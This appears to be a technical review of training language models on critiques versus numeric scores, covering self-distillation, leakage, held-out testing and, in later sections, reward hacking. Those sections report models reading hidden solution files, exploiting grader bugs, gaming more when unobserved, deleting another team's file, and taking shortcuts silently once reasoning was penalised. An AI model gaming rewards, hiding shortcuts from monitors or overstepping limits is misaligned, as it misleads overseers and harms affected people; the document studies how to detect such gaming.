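LiveCodeBench pairs each programming problem with test cases that a correct program must pass. Hübotter and colleagues trained their model on all the problems using half of the test cases, then evaluated it on the same problems using all of the test cases. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, 2026) instead kept half of the problems out of training. They trained each of three models four times with each method, for 200 steps per run. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

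| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the problems they had practised, but it left every model slightly or substantially worse at new problems than before training. New test cases for the practised problems hardly revealed this, because a program that passes half of a problem's tests usually passes the rest. SDPO also reduced the number of different solutions the models wrote for each practised problem, which suggests that they were memorising answers.

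Stopping training early had also favoured SDPO. At 80 steps it was ahead of GRPO on the practised problems, as Hübotter and colleagues had found, but with the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps.

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and the use of software tools, one subject at a time. Average accuracy on the trained subject rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. But SDPO training on any of the four sciences lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point. SDPO training on tool use instead slightly improved the other subjects but lowered accuracy on tool use itself from 57.9% to 53.5%.

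To see why, they compared the direction in which each method moved the model's weights with the direction in which GRPO would move them if it could train on the held-out programming problems. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means that the method partly works against that reference update. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO's update from the practised problems had a similarity of +0.12 and SDPO's −0.17. Using a GRPO update as the reference may favour GRPO, though the accuracy figures agree with the result. SDPO's richer feedback made its updates vary far less between runs than GRPO's, but for this model they consistently moved the weights in the wrong direction.

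### What the self-teacher's extra information added

Self-distillation depends on privileged information, which is available during training but not when the model is used. In a method called OPSD, this information is a reference solution. An improvement after OPSD training doesn't show that the reference solution caused it, because the self-teacher often has another advantage too.

Qwen3 models can think at length before answering, and developers can switch this off. In OPSD, the self-teacher usually has thinking on and the model it teaches has it off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the thinking and the solution separately, then tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with thinking off, where it had scored 19.3% before training.

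| What the self-teacher read | Self-teacher with thinking on | Self-teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The gains came from the thinking mode, and the correct solution helped no more than an irrelevant one. Training had mostly taught the model to think at length when thinking was supposed to be off. Many of its answers contained the marker that closes a thinking trace.

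Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern with three sizes of Qwen3. When tested with thinking off, models whose self-teacher saw only the problem outscored those whose self-teacher also saw the solution. The differences were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest, though the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

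The self-teachers could use the solution to answer questions. On problems that the 8-billion-weight model had failed 12 times out of 12, reading the solution raised its accuracy on fresh attempts from 0% to 58.6%. They were much worse at recognising mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal showed them partial attempts containing an error, the self-teachers flagged only 13% to 25.5% of those attempts, even with the solution in view. Maniparambil and colleagues likewise found that a self-teacher reading the solution couldn't reliably tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem.

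These findings weaken Kara and Ersoy's comparison with GRPO, because their self-teacher had thinking on and their model had it off. Their comparison between critiques and solutions is more reliable, since both runs used the same thinking modes. But they had no run in which the self-teacher was given nothing extra. In the table above, giving a self-teacher nothing extra beat giving it the solution by 11.5 points, so a critique could beat a solution just by doing less harm.

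Privileged information can also damage models that already think at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with thinking turned on, using a self-teacher that was given full solutions. All five did worse on competition mathematics after training. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while the score of a 7-billion-weight Olmo model fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

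The harm appeared mainly when the models could write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they were as accurate as before or more so, but with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, their accuracy stayed the same or fell. A long answer lets a thinking model recheck a step, go back and try another method. A self-teacher that is given the solution doesn't need to do this, so it gives low probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe", and the model learns to write them less often. Showing the self-teacher only the final answer did less harm.

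A critique may have the opposite effect. Maniparambil and colleagues measured how often the self-teacher's most likely next word after an error in a logic puzzle was a word of reconsideration, such as "wait" or "but". When the self-teacher was given the solution, the rate was 4.9%, the same as after correct sentences. When it was given a critique, the rate was 23.9% after errors and 7.7% after correct sentences. The damage that Kaur and colleagues found is therefore not enough reason for a developer to reject critiques without testing them.

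### Comparing kinds of feedback

Robert and Qader rank the information a self-teacher could be shown according to whether the model could work it out at test time. A model can learn to produce a plan or notice a faulty step, but it can't learn to know an answer before working on the question. On this view, a final answer is the worst thing to show the self-teacher, and a full solution isn't much better. Plans, hints, error messages and critiques of the faulty step should be more useful.

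One experiment in their review supports the top and bottom of this ranking. On a set of exam questions, a model scored 59.5% after training with a teacher given the final answer, 63.0% with a teacher given nothing extra, and 71.3% with a teacher given step-by-step hints. The teacher was a stronger model, so the result may not hold for self-distillation. Giving the teacher a rubric, or list of criteria for a good answer, kept the model's answers varied but did little to improve accuracy.

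Robert and Qader say that the evidence only partly supports their ranking. They rate critiques and error messages favourably based on Kara and Ersoy's 30 test problems and on Hübotter and colleagues' coding result, which didn't extend to new problems. No experiment has compared all these kinds of feedback on the same models and tasks.

The wording of a critique can also matter. Kara and Ersoy told their critic to copy the correct steps word for word, then replace the first wrong step with a right one without repeating the mistake. They had noticed that the self-teacher tends to continue a text the way its prompt does. When the critique repeated a wrong step in full before correcting it, the self-teacher gave the mistake a higher probability, and the update would have reinforced it. When the critique marked a step as correct without copying it, the self-teacher gave some other wording a higher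 probability, and the update would have discouraged a good step. They based this on individual examples and didn't train a model on each version.

This seems to conflict with Maniparambil and colleagues' finding that quoting the error helped the self-teacher react in the right place. But their quotes were at most ten words long, and each was followed by an explanation of the mistake. On another set of solutions, in which people had marked the errors, the researchers found that their critiques turned the self-teacher away from the mistake only when the quoted words were excluded from the measurement. A short quote with a correction is probably safer than a full copy of the faulty step.

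### Training on both

Most methods for training on critiques already use scores somewhere, so developers are usually deciding whether to add critiques to scores. Critique-GRPO combines the two, using critiques to find better answers and scores to learn from them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, began with a model that had stopped improving under score-only training and still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions. They gave it critiques of its failed answers and let it try again.

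With a critique that only marked the answer as wrong, the model solved 7% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55%. This supports the view that the explanation is what makes a critique useful, and it agrees with Robert and Qader's low opinion of final answers.

During training, Critique-GRPO generates revisions only when every first attempt has failed. A checker scores the revisions, and the program keeps a few, choosing correct ones first. The model then learns from the original attempts and the chosen revisions, using their scores. Across eight sets of reasoning questions, Qwen3-8B averaged about 4.5 points higher with Critique-GRPO than with GRPO.

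Zhang and colleagues also report that a model trained on its own critiques scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This was 16.7 points more than with GRPO, a difference of five questions out of 30. Robert and Qader warn that two runs of the same model on such a test can differ by as much as 15 points, so the average over eight sets is better evidence.

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to recommend products. A model suggested an item, a second model playing the customer gave it a rating and a short review, and the first model suggested another. In one example, the first model suggested *Twilight* to a reader of fantasy adventures, learned that the reader wanted "less romance and more adventure", and switched to *The Lightning Thief*. Training used the scores of both suggestions.

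Chen and colleagues compared this with a score-only method that started from the same model and considered the same number of suggestions. The share of customers whose next purchase was among the top 20 suggestions rose from 6.6% to 7.3% for phones and accessories, from 3.8% to 4.4% for baby products and from 8.0% to 8.2% for books. Training took 1.47 times as long.

In the same study, replacing the written feedback with "I like it" or "I do not like it" worked about as well as giving the model no written feedback. Giving it another customer's review of the same product worked worse than giving it none. A critique can therefore do harm when it describes somebody else's taste, even if it is a sensible comment on the product.

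The weight update can also include separate terms for scores and critiques. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles for 100 steps, then tested it on larger puzzles than those it had trained on. Adding a critique term to GRPO raised accuracy by 5.5 points. This was no better than adding a self-teacher that read the solution, which raised accuracy by 5.8 points, but adding a critique to the solution raised it by another 3.9.

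The model's own critiques were nearly as useful as those from a stronger model, GPT-5 mini. Accuracy was 56.7% with the solution alone, 59.3% with the model's own critiques added and 60.6% with GPT-5 mini's. Both critics could see the correct solution. A smaller trial used four puzzles that a related model had failed 64 times each. Training with GRPO solved one puzzle, apparently by luck, and training with critiques solved two of the other three. Each method was run only once.

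### Using scores to filter revisions

Critique-GRPO and RLTF both score the revisions so that training doesn't reinforce bad corrections, but the scorer can miss some of them. A program that checks only the final answer will accept a revision that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, which is especially likely if the critique gave the answer away. In creative writing, the score is another opinion, which may share the critic's mistakes.

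Filtered training data should include some failures as well as successes. Chen and colleagues got worse results when they trained on only the second suggestions than when they also included the first ones, presumably because the model had fewer failures to learn from.

Developers can also filter the critiques before training. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger one's answers, and only selected critiques go to the self-teacher. Before each pass through the data, the stronger model writes new answers and the weaker one writes new critiques. This method doesn't require revisions, but a critique that passes the filter may still not change the self-teacher's predictions in a useful way.

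### Whether a score weakens the critique beside it

Butler's pupils made little use of a comment when it came with a grade. Testing for a similar effect in a model would require giving it the same critique with and without a score, which none of these experiments did. In Chen and colleagues' study, every review came with a rating. Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step critiques all ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

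Hübotter and colleagues found that stronger models did slightly worse when training mixed GRPO's advantages with SDPO's, which is the nearest thing to a negative result for using both scores and critiques. But the two methods produced separate updates, and the self-teacher never read a score next to a critique. Updates that point in different directions can partly cancel out even if the self-teacher made full use of the feedback.

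Maniparambil and colleagues' gains show that a critique can still be useful when the model is also learning from scores, but not whether it would be more useful alone. Chen and colleagues could easily test this directly by adding a version of their experiment that deletes the rating from the prompt and leaves the review unchanged. They should also test accurate and random ratings separately, because a misleading rating could do harm by giving wrong information as well as by drawing attention away from the review.

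### Matching the signal to the task

When a program can check answers reliably, as in much of mathematics, scores are the better starting point. GRPO improved all three models on new programming problems, and it needs no critic. Critiques are worth adding for problems where every attempt fails, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from those. The checker's results can then determine which revisions to keep. Critiques help less when an attempt is already going well. Robert and Qader cite work in which a teacher's word-by-word guidance helped mainly on failing attempts and was little more than noise on successful ones.

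Code and software tools often already produce informative error messages. A developer can use them cautiously by letting the model read the message, revise its program and rerun the tests, then training on the results with scores. This extends Critique-GRPO from mathematics to code, so it needs a small trial first. SDPO learns faster at the start, but a developer using it to build a general coding model should expect overfitting.

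Overfitting matters less if the model only has to solve one hard problem. SDPO can train the model on feedback from its failed attempts at that problem. According to Robert and Qader, Hübotter and colleagues found that this took a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success.

There is more reason to use critiques throughout training when people judge the work by opinion, as they do with a travel chapter. A score doesn't show why a chapter is dull, and no exact checker is available to make up for that. The evidence is modest, since the coach's guidance in Ye and colleagues' writing test beat scores by less than a point. The critiques also have to fit each answer, so someone should read a sample of them before training starts. If many are generic or wrong, ordinary scores are probably better until the critic improves.

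Maniparambil and colleagues' results with self-critiques suggest that a critic that is inexpensive to run may be good enough when it has an answer key. A small model may not be a good enough critic without a key, since the smallest model in their study usually missed its own errors even with one.

### Held-out tests that reveal a bad choice

The developer should set aside whole problems before training, then compare three models on them: the original, one trained on scores and one trained with critiques. New test cases for the training problems aren't enough. If the model trained with critiques does worse than the original on new problems, as happened with SDPO, it has probably memorised its training set. If it beats the original but not the model trained on scores, the critiques aren't worth the extra resources they require.

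Other subjects and skills need testing too, because a model that improves in chemistry may get worse at physics. Ye and colleagues' best writing model became worse at following instructions. Tests of a thinking model should allow answers as long as users will allow, because a short limit can hide problems, as it did with Kaur and colleagues' models.

Average accuracy can rise while a model's answers become less varied. In one study that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more consistent on problems it could already solve but lost its occasional successes on harder ones. This would leave developers worse off if they plan to sample many answers and keep the best.

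A further training run should leave out the critiques or replace them with critiques of other answers. If the gain remains, something other than the critiques caused it, such as the self-teacher's thinking mode. Robert and Qader recommend using equal amounts of compute in such comparisons and repeating them outside the Qwen family, where even random rewards have sometimes raised scores. The amount of text generated can be a misleading measure of compute. In one measurement they cite, a self-distillation step on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2 seconds, although self-distillation generates far less text.

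On tasks without a checker, the final comparison should use human raters, or at least a judge that took no part in training, because a model can learn to suit one judge. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. If the training judge prefers the new model and the raters don't, the developer should stop training on that judge's feedback and find out what it has been rewarding.

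## Detecting gaming by models

A model trained long enough against one judge produces more of whatever that judge overrates, even if the work gets worse. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A score is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for quality. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the proxy after quality has begun to fall.

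Suppose a model writes travel chapters in three styles. An AI judge and readers both give plain chapters 4 out of 10. Vivid chapters get 7 from the judge and 8 from readers. Chapters crammed with place names get 9 from the judge, which counts each name as a specific detail, but only 3 from readers. The model starts with 75% plain chapters, 20% vivid and 5% crammed. Each round of training doubles a style's probability, relative to the others, for every extra point the judge gives it.

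| Rounds of training | Crammed chapters | Judge's average | Readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 41% | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 79% | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 8.9 | 3.3 |

After one round, both averages have risen, because vivid chapters have replaced many of the plain ones. A developer who checked the judge against readers only at that point would see nothing wrong. Two rounds later, readers like the chapters less than they did before training.

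The Swiss pupils who chose short anagrams when the grade counted only the number solved were also maximising a proxy, but they had to want the points. The model in this example had no such motive. It sometimes wrote crammed chapters by chance, these scored highest, and the algorithm made them more likely. This could happen even if the model had no information that there was a judge.

### Shortcuts in recent models

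Reward hacking is hard to measure because someone usually has to decide what counts as a hack in each run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by planting opportunities to hack. Models played text games such as Wordle with access to a mock file system. One hidden file contained the solution, and the game's source code had an exploitable bug. A program recorded a hack whenever a model opened the file or used the bug.

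Roth and colleagues then made three puzzles harder in steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. They ran five models ten times at each of five difficulty levels. For most models and puzzles, hacking became steadily more common as the puzzle got harder.

Students who struggle with a tutoring program also click through more hints, perhaps because they are frustrated. Training can produce a similar habit in a model even if frustration plays no role. Suppose a model tries a shortcut in 2% of its rollouts and the shortcut always works. If its honest attempts succeed half the time, shortcuts make up about 4% of the rollouts that training rewards. If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, shortcuts make up about 67%. Roth and colleagues tested finished models and didn't train any, so they couldn't see whether the habit arises this way.

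All five models hacked less when the prompt included an instruction to follow the rules, and even less when it included an explicit ban on hacking, but some hacking continued. In runs of ten Wordle games with a continuous memory, models often played several games before their first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again.

In the full test of 12 models on 21 games, models hacked at least once in an average of 17.2% of three-game runs. The averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But a model's use of one kind of hack did not reliably predict its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution, yet it exploited the bugs in 28% of runs. A developer who tests for only one kind of hack could therefore approve a model that uses others.

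These rates probably include some innocent behaviour, because the program counted any reading of the hidden file, even by a model that was just looking around and had not been told to leave it alone. The runs in which the prompt forbade hacking are better evidence, since a model that opened the file in those runs had been told not to.

The newest models vary even more. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. These tests differ too much from Roth and colleagues' tests to show a trend, but the 0.8% rate suggests that developers can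 make reward hacking rare.

A model can also apply a habit learned on trivial tasks to serious ones. The experiments in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to hack tasks where doing so caused only minor harm. The rate of successful hacks then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would cause serious harm. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which made it easier for the habit to spread.

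Some gaming looks more calculated. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on the model's beliefs about whether anyone was overseeing the work, how capable the grader was and whether partial success earned points. A student who copies only when the teacher has left the room behaves similarly. But the student has a reason for wanting the grade, such as a university place, whereas training can build this sensitivity into a model simply because hacks that the grader caught scored badly.

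### When the critique becomes the target

Comments give a student no total to raise, so critiques might likewise be harder for a model to game than scores. They would lose that advantage if a developer converted them into a reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained AI judges that compare two answers, write a critique of them and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge only for choosing correctly, which it can do half the time by guessing. They found that even in strong models, 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. One judge said that two answers about the French Revolution were both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human critic had also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

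Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for matching the critiques that people had written. The first version of this reward used recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. If the human made three points, a critique with thirty points that included those three would score 100%. The model learned to write far too many criticisms. Its training reward rose, but its results on separate tests got worse.

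They replaced recall with a measure called F1, which also takes account of precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The thirty-point critique has a precision of 10%, so its F1 is 0.18, below the 0.5 it had to exceed to earn the reward. This requirement worked at first, but later in training the model began repeating identical criticisms. Its reward for matching people rose while its choices between answers became less accurate.

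Repetition can raise F1 if the comparing model counts every copy. Suppose the human critique makes two points, and the model's critique makes one of them plus one wrong point. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5 and the model's critique just misses the reward. If the model repeats the matching point nine more times, precision rises to 10/11 and F1 to about 0.65. Wang and colleagues eventually told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first.

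A student who has learned that the teacher likes criticism of sources might add some to every essay, but would probably stop before writing the same sentence ten times, because it would look absurd. A model has no such embarrassment, and training won't discourage the repetition unless the reward penalizes it.

Not every method of training on critiques has this weakness. A model that revises its answer after reading a critique, or learns from a self-teacher that has read one, isn't directly maximising anything the critic measures. But a critic with a consistent bias still pushes the model in one direction. Praise for being concise, for example, made Luo and colleagues' model write shorter and shorter answers.

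### Judges that reward the surface

A judge's vocabulary can hint at what it rewards. Wang and colleagues compared critiques from a judge trained only on correct choices with critiques from one also trained to match people. The first judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and relied more on general praise, such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". The second used 4,436, including more words that identify a fault, such as "incorrect" and "unrelated".

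If a judge praises almost any long, orderly answer as comprehensive, a model trained on its scores will tend to write long, orderly answers. Students do something similar when they add headings and a longer bibliography for a teacher who marks quickly. But students can usually guess that another teacher would want something else, while a model trained on one judge's scores gets no signal about what anyone else would want.

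A written rubric should make a judge less vague, but a model can game the rubric too. A rubric that gives a point for each item covered, with no penalty for padding, works like the recall reward that led to too many criticisms. If a history rubric includes the item "explains how each cause led to war", the judge might give the point to an essay that just ends every paragraph with "and this led to war". Adding items that penalise irrelevant or repeated material helps, though the judge still has to recognise it.

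Graders can make mistakes in ordinary marking even with a rubric. In Lu and colleagues' economics course, GPT-4o sometimes disagreed with a human expert when it applied the marking guide. When a teacher uses such a grader once, errors in different directions partly cancel out. Training a model to score well with the grader is riskier, because the model's answers will shift towards the cases where the grader is too generous.

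Asking another model whether a critique is sound may not catch these mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried this on 49 critiques they had checked by hand. GPT-5 mini judged 49% of them correctly when it had no human critique to compare them with, and 86% when it compared their main points with those of a human critic. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest giving a judge a human reference wherever possible.

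### Cues that only the self-teacher can see

Self-distillation can also fail through leakage, in which the model learns cues tied to the privileged information instead of the skill it needs to do the task without that information.

Suppose that half the reference solutions to a type of problem use algebra and half use geometry. A self-teacher given an algebra solution assigns a 90% probability to starting with algebra, and one given a geometry solution assigns 10%. The model is given only the question, so it can't distinguish the two cases, and the best it can do across such problems is to assign algebra 50%.

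*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) expresses the remaining gap as mutual information, which is how much the reference solution reduces uncertainty about the next token once the question and the text so far are known. In this example it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. As long as it is above zero, better reasoning can't make the model match the self-teacher exactly. The model can get closer only by memorising which solution came with which training question, which doesn't help on new questions.

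At first, the useful part of the self-teacher's guidance outweighs this problem, so accuracy rises quickly. Once the model has learned most of what it can use, the part that depends on the reference dominates. Li and colleagues report that performance under SDPO peaked early and then declined, including on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions outside the model's training data. Leakage may also help explain why SDPO made models worse at new programming problems in Adhinarta and colleagues' tests.

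*DemoPSD* treats a large difference between the model's predictions and the self-teacher's as a sign of leakage, so it has the model follow the self-teacher less closely there. This method did better than SDPO and GRPO on science questions. But a good critique also causes large differences. In the earlier Python example, the feedback "Don't include n" made the self-teacher far less likely to write the plus sign, which was the correction the model needed. A developer who uses critiques should check that this method doesn't suppress the corrections they produce.

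In *MASS*, Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026) gave the self-teacher several versions of the reference solution, each with different parts hidden, and averaged its predictions so that no single route through the problem dominated. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% on three sets of competition problems before training, 69.0% after ordinary self-distillation and 73.2% after their method. The order was the same for the other three models they tested. Ordinary self-distillation also gradually removed words such as "wait" and "perhaps" from the models' reasoning, as it had in Kaur and colleagues' experiments.

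A student who practises with the answer key open runs a similar risk, as the exam results of the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot showed. But a student can notice the problem, put the key away and try again. In self-distillation, the self-teacher has the answer key at every step, and the developer has to test the model without the key to find out what it has learned.

Both remedies were designed for reference solutions. A critique that includes "the answer is 12" should cause as much leakage as a reference solution, but "You divided before subtracting" should cause less, because the model could have found that mistake by rereading its own work.

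### A penalty on what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to detect shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

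Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If actual shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent, or about four times as many silent shortcuts as at the start. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for hacking terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a successful shortcut, loses 0.3 points if it mentions the shortcut, and gets 0 for an honest failure. Training then favours leaving the shortcut unmentioned, because that scores 1 point rather than 0.7. But even a shortcut the model mentions scores higher than an honest failure, so training does not discourage the shortcut itself.

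Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although the comparison involves only one small run of each kind.

The penalty changed the model's description of its work much more than the work itself. A student who loses marks for writing "I guessed this one" may likewise keep guessing but stop admitting it. Unlike the student, the model may not be hiding anything on purpose, since the update only has to make some words less likely, but its written reasoning becomes just as unreliable.

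A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained openly available models with the usual penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. The models learned to hack the reward while writing as if they were solving the problem. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to its old, honest wording while training for a higher score changed the solutions.

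It is safest for developers who train on critiques to critique the finished work and the actions taken, and to leave the reasoning alone. For example, a critique might be "Your program edits the test file." Criticizing the model for writing that it would edit the file encourages it to leave such plans out of its reasoning. Google's run used a numerical penalty, so it doesn't show that a written critique would have the same effect. Self-distillation usually trains the model on its reasoning as well as its answer, so it may change the reasoning even if the critique doesn't mention it.

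### Checks for gaming

Held-out tests detect gaming best when they change the grader as well as the problems. If a model has learned to exploit a bug in the scoring program, it may exploit the same bug on new problems and appear to have improved. The developer can fix the bug, or write a second scoring program from scratch, and see whether the improvement remains. Developers can also plant shortcuts, such as a file of answers that the model can find, and count how often it cheats. Comparing easy tasks with hard ones will show whether the model cheats mainly when it can't solve the task honestly.

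After self-distillation, the held-out test must not include any critiques or solutions. The developer should run it at regular intervals during training, because leakage often appears as an early gain followed by a decline. An answer that refers to feedback the user never gave is another warning sign.

A second judge should come from a different model family and use instructions that played no part in the first judge's training score. It should score versions of the model saved throughout training, not only the last one. In the travel example, a judge that agreed with readers would have shown quality falling after the first round. Two judges can both score long answers too highly, though, so it helps to compare answers of similar length and have people rate some of them.

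Reading samples of a model's work catches hacks that no one thought to test for. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for hacks by OpenAI's o3. On research tasks, its staff began with runs whose scores were suspiciously high. They then read every run on the tasks where they had found hacks and found many more, because many attempts at hacking had failed and so had not produced suspicious scores. On tasks scored only as pass or fail, where no score stands out, METR had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so a person still had to check the results.

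The sample should therefore include random outputs as well as the best-scoring ones. If a model hacks in 5% of its outputs, reading 60 random outputs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one hack. If it hacks in 0.8%, the same chance requires reading about 370. Readers should examine the files the model opened and the changes it made before they read its reasoning, since the shortcut may not appear in the reasoning.

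## Testing whether models ignore feedback or respond to its tone

A language model processes every word of its prompt, so it can't leave a comment unread as a student can. But it can still repeat a mistake that a critique has just explained. Threats and permission affect students, and they can also change what a model does, though less predictably.

### Correct feedback without a correct answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal feedback. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view.

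The explanations helped a lot. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" But every model fell short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models remained 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on the science questions in GPQA.

Jiang and colleagues sorted the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten attempts. Depending on the test, 63% to 100% of these errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Some of these percentages are based on very few errors (86% on GPQA is consistent with six out of seven). The models also date from early 2025, so the share may be quite different in current ones.

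The cause is unclear. Neither a model's confidence in its first answer, the number of steps in the problem, nor the likely familiarity of the subject predicted whether the model would get stuck. Different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong, even though they could have found the right one by elimination.

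Some of these failures may have little to do with ignoring feedback. A student who reads "try integrating by parts" may understand the advice and then get the integral wrong. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) distinguishes three failures in models: ignoring the feedback, following it but making a new error later, and spoiling a part that was already correct. Only the first resembles a student skipping the comment.

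Seeing a failure can make a small model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models that write commands, known as calls, to software tools. Before seeing a call fail, the models never chose that exact call as their answer. With the failed call and its error message in the prompt, they repeated it word for word on 19% of items. The effect was nearly as large when a neutral message replaced the error, so most of it came from having the call in the prompt. In a separate test on repairing code, error messages made models slightly less likely to reproduce the faulty program, but this effect was much weaker than the tendency to copy.

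A model's ability to use feedback is partly separate from its ability to solve problems unaided. *Seq@K* (2026) compared models' success within a fixed number of attempts, with and without feedback after each failure, and found that the models' ranking could differ between the two conditions. A developer choosing a model to learn from critiques should therefore test candidates with critiques.

### A missed critique during training

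If a model fails to use a critique when revising an answer, the revised answer is usually wrong too. A developer with a checker can discard that answer and lose only some computing time. Self-distillation produces no revised answer to check, so the same failure is harder to notice.

In the earlier Python example, a self-teacher that ignored the feedback would give the mistaken plus sign the same 90% probability as the model, so the model would learn nothing. If the self-teacher's prompt also contained the failed program and it tended to copy that program, the probability might rise to 97%. The advantage would then be ln(0.97 / 0.90) = +0.07, so training would slightly reinforce the mistake.

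Developers can check for this before training by measuring the self-teacher's probabilities at known errors, first with the right critique and then with a critique of another answer. Checking whether the self-teacher can solve the problem isn't enough, because Qiu and Agarwal's self-teachers could often solve it and still miss errors.

More detailed feedback won't necessarily fix the problem. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a generic warning interrupted an agent when a critic predicted failure. Replacing the warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model helped Qwen-3-8B slightly, but it still did no better than without any interruption. The same change made MiniMax-M2.1 perform substantially worse.

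### Polite, rude and threatening prompts

Experiments on politeness have found small effects in conflicting directions. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite wording and 84.8% with very rude wording, a difference of two questions.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that three other models usually did slightly better with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones. Most differences were not statistically significant, and those that were occurred in humanities subjects such as philosophy and law. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect.

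A larger test of GPT-4o suggests that chance could easily produce such gaps. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 570 questions ten times in each tone. Accuracy averaged 88.63% with flattering prompts and 88.47% with very polite ones, a gap of about one question. Across identical runs of the very polite prompts, accuracy ranged from 87.72% to 89.82%.

Some models may be more sensitive to tone. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared five levels of politeness in three languages and found a range of 11.5% for a Llama model. The effects depended on the language, the model and the earlier conversation, so a developer can't assume a tone that helps one model will help another.

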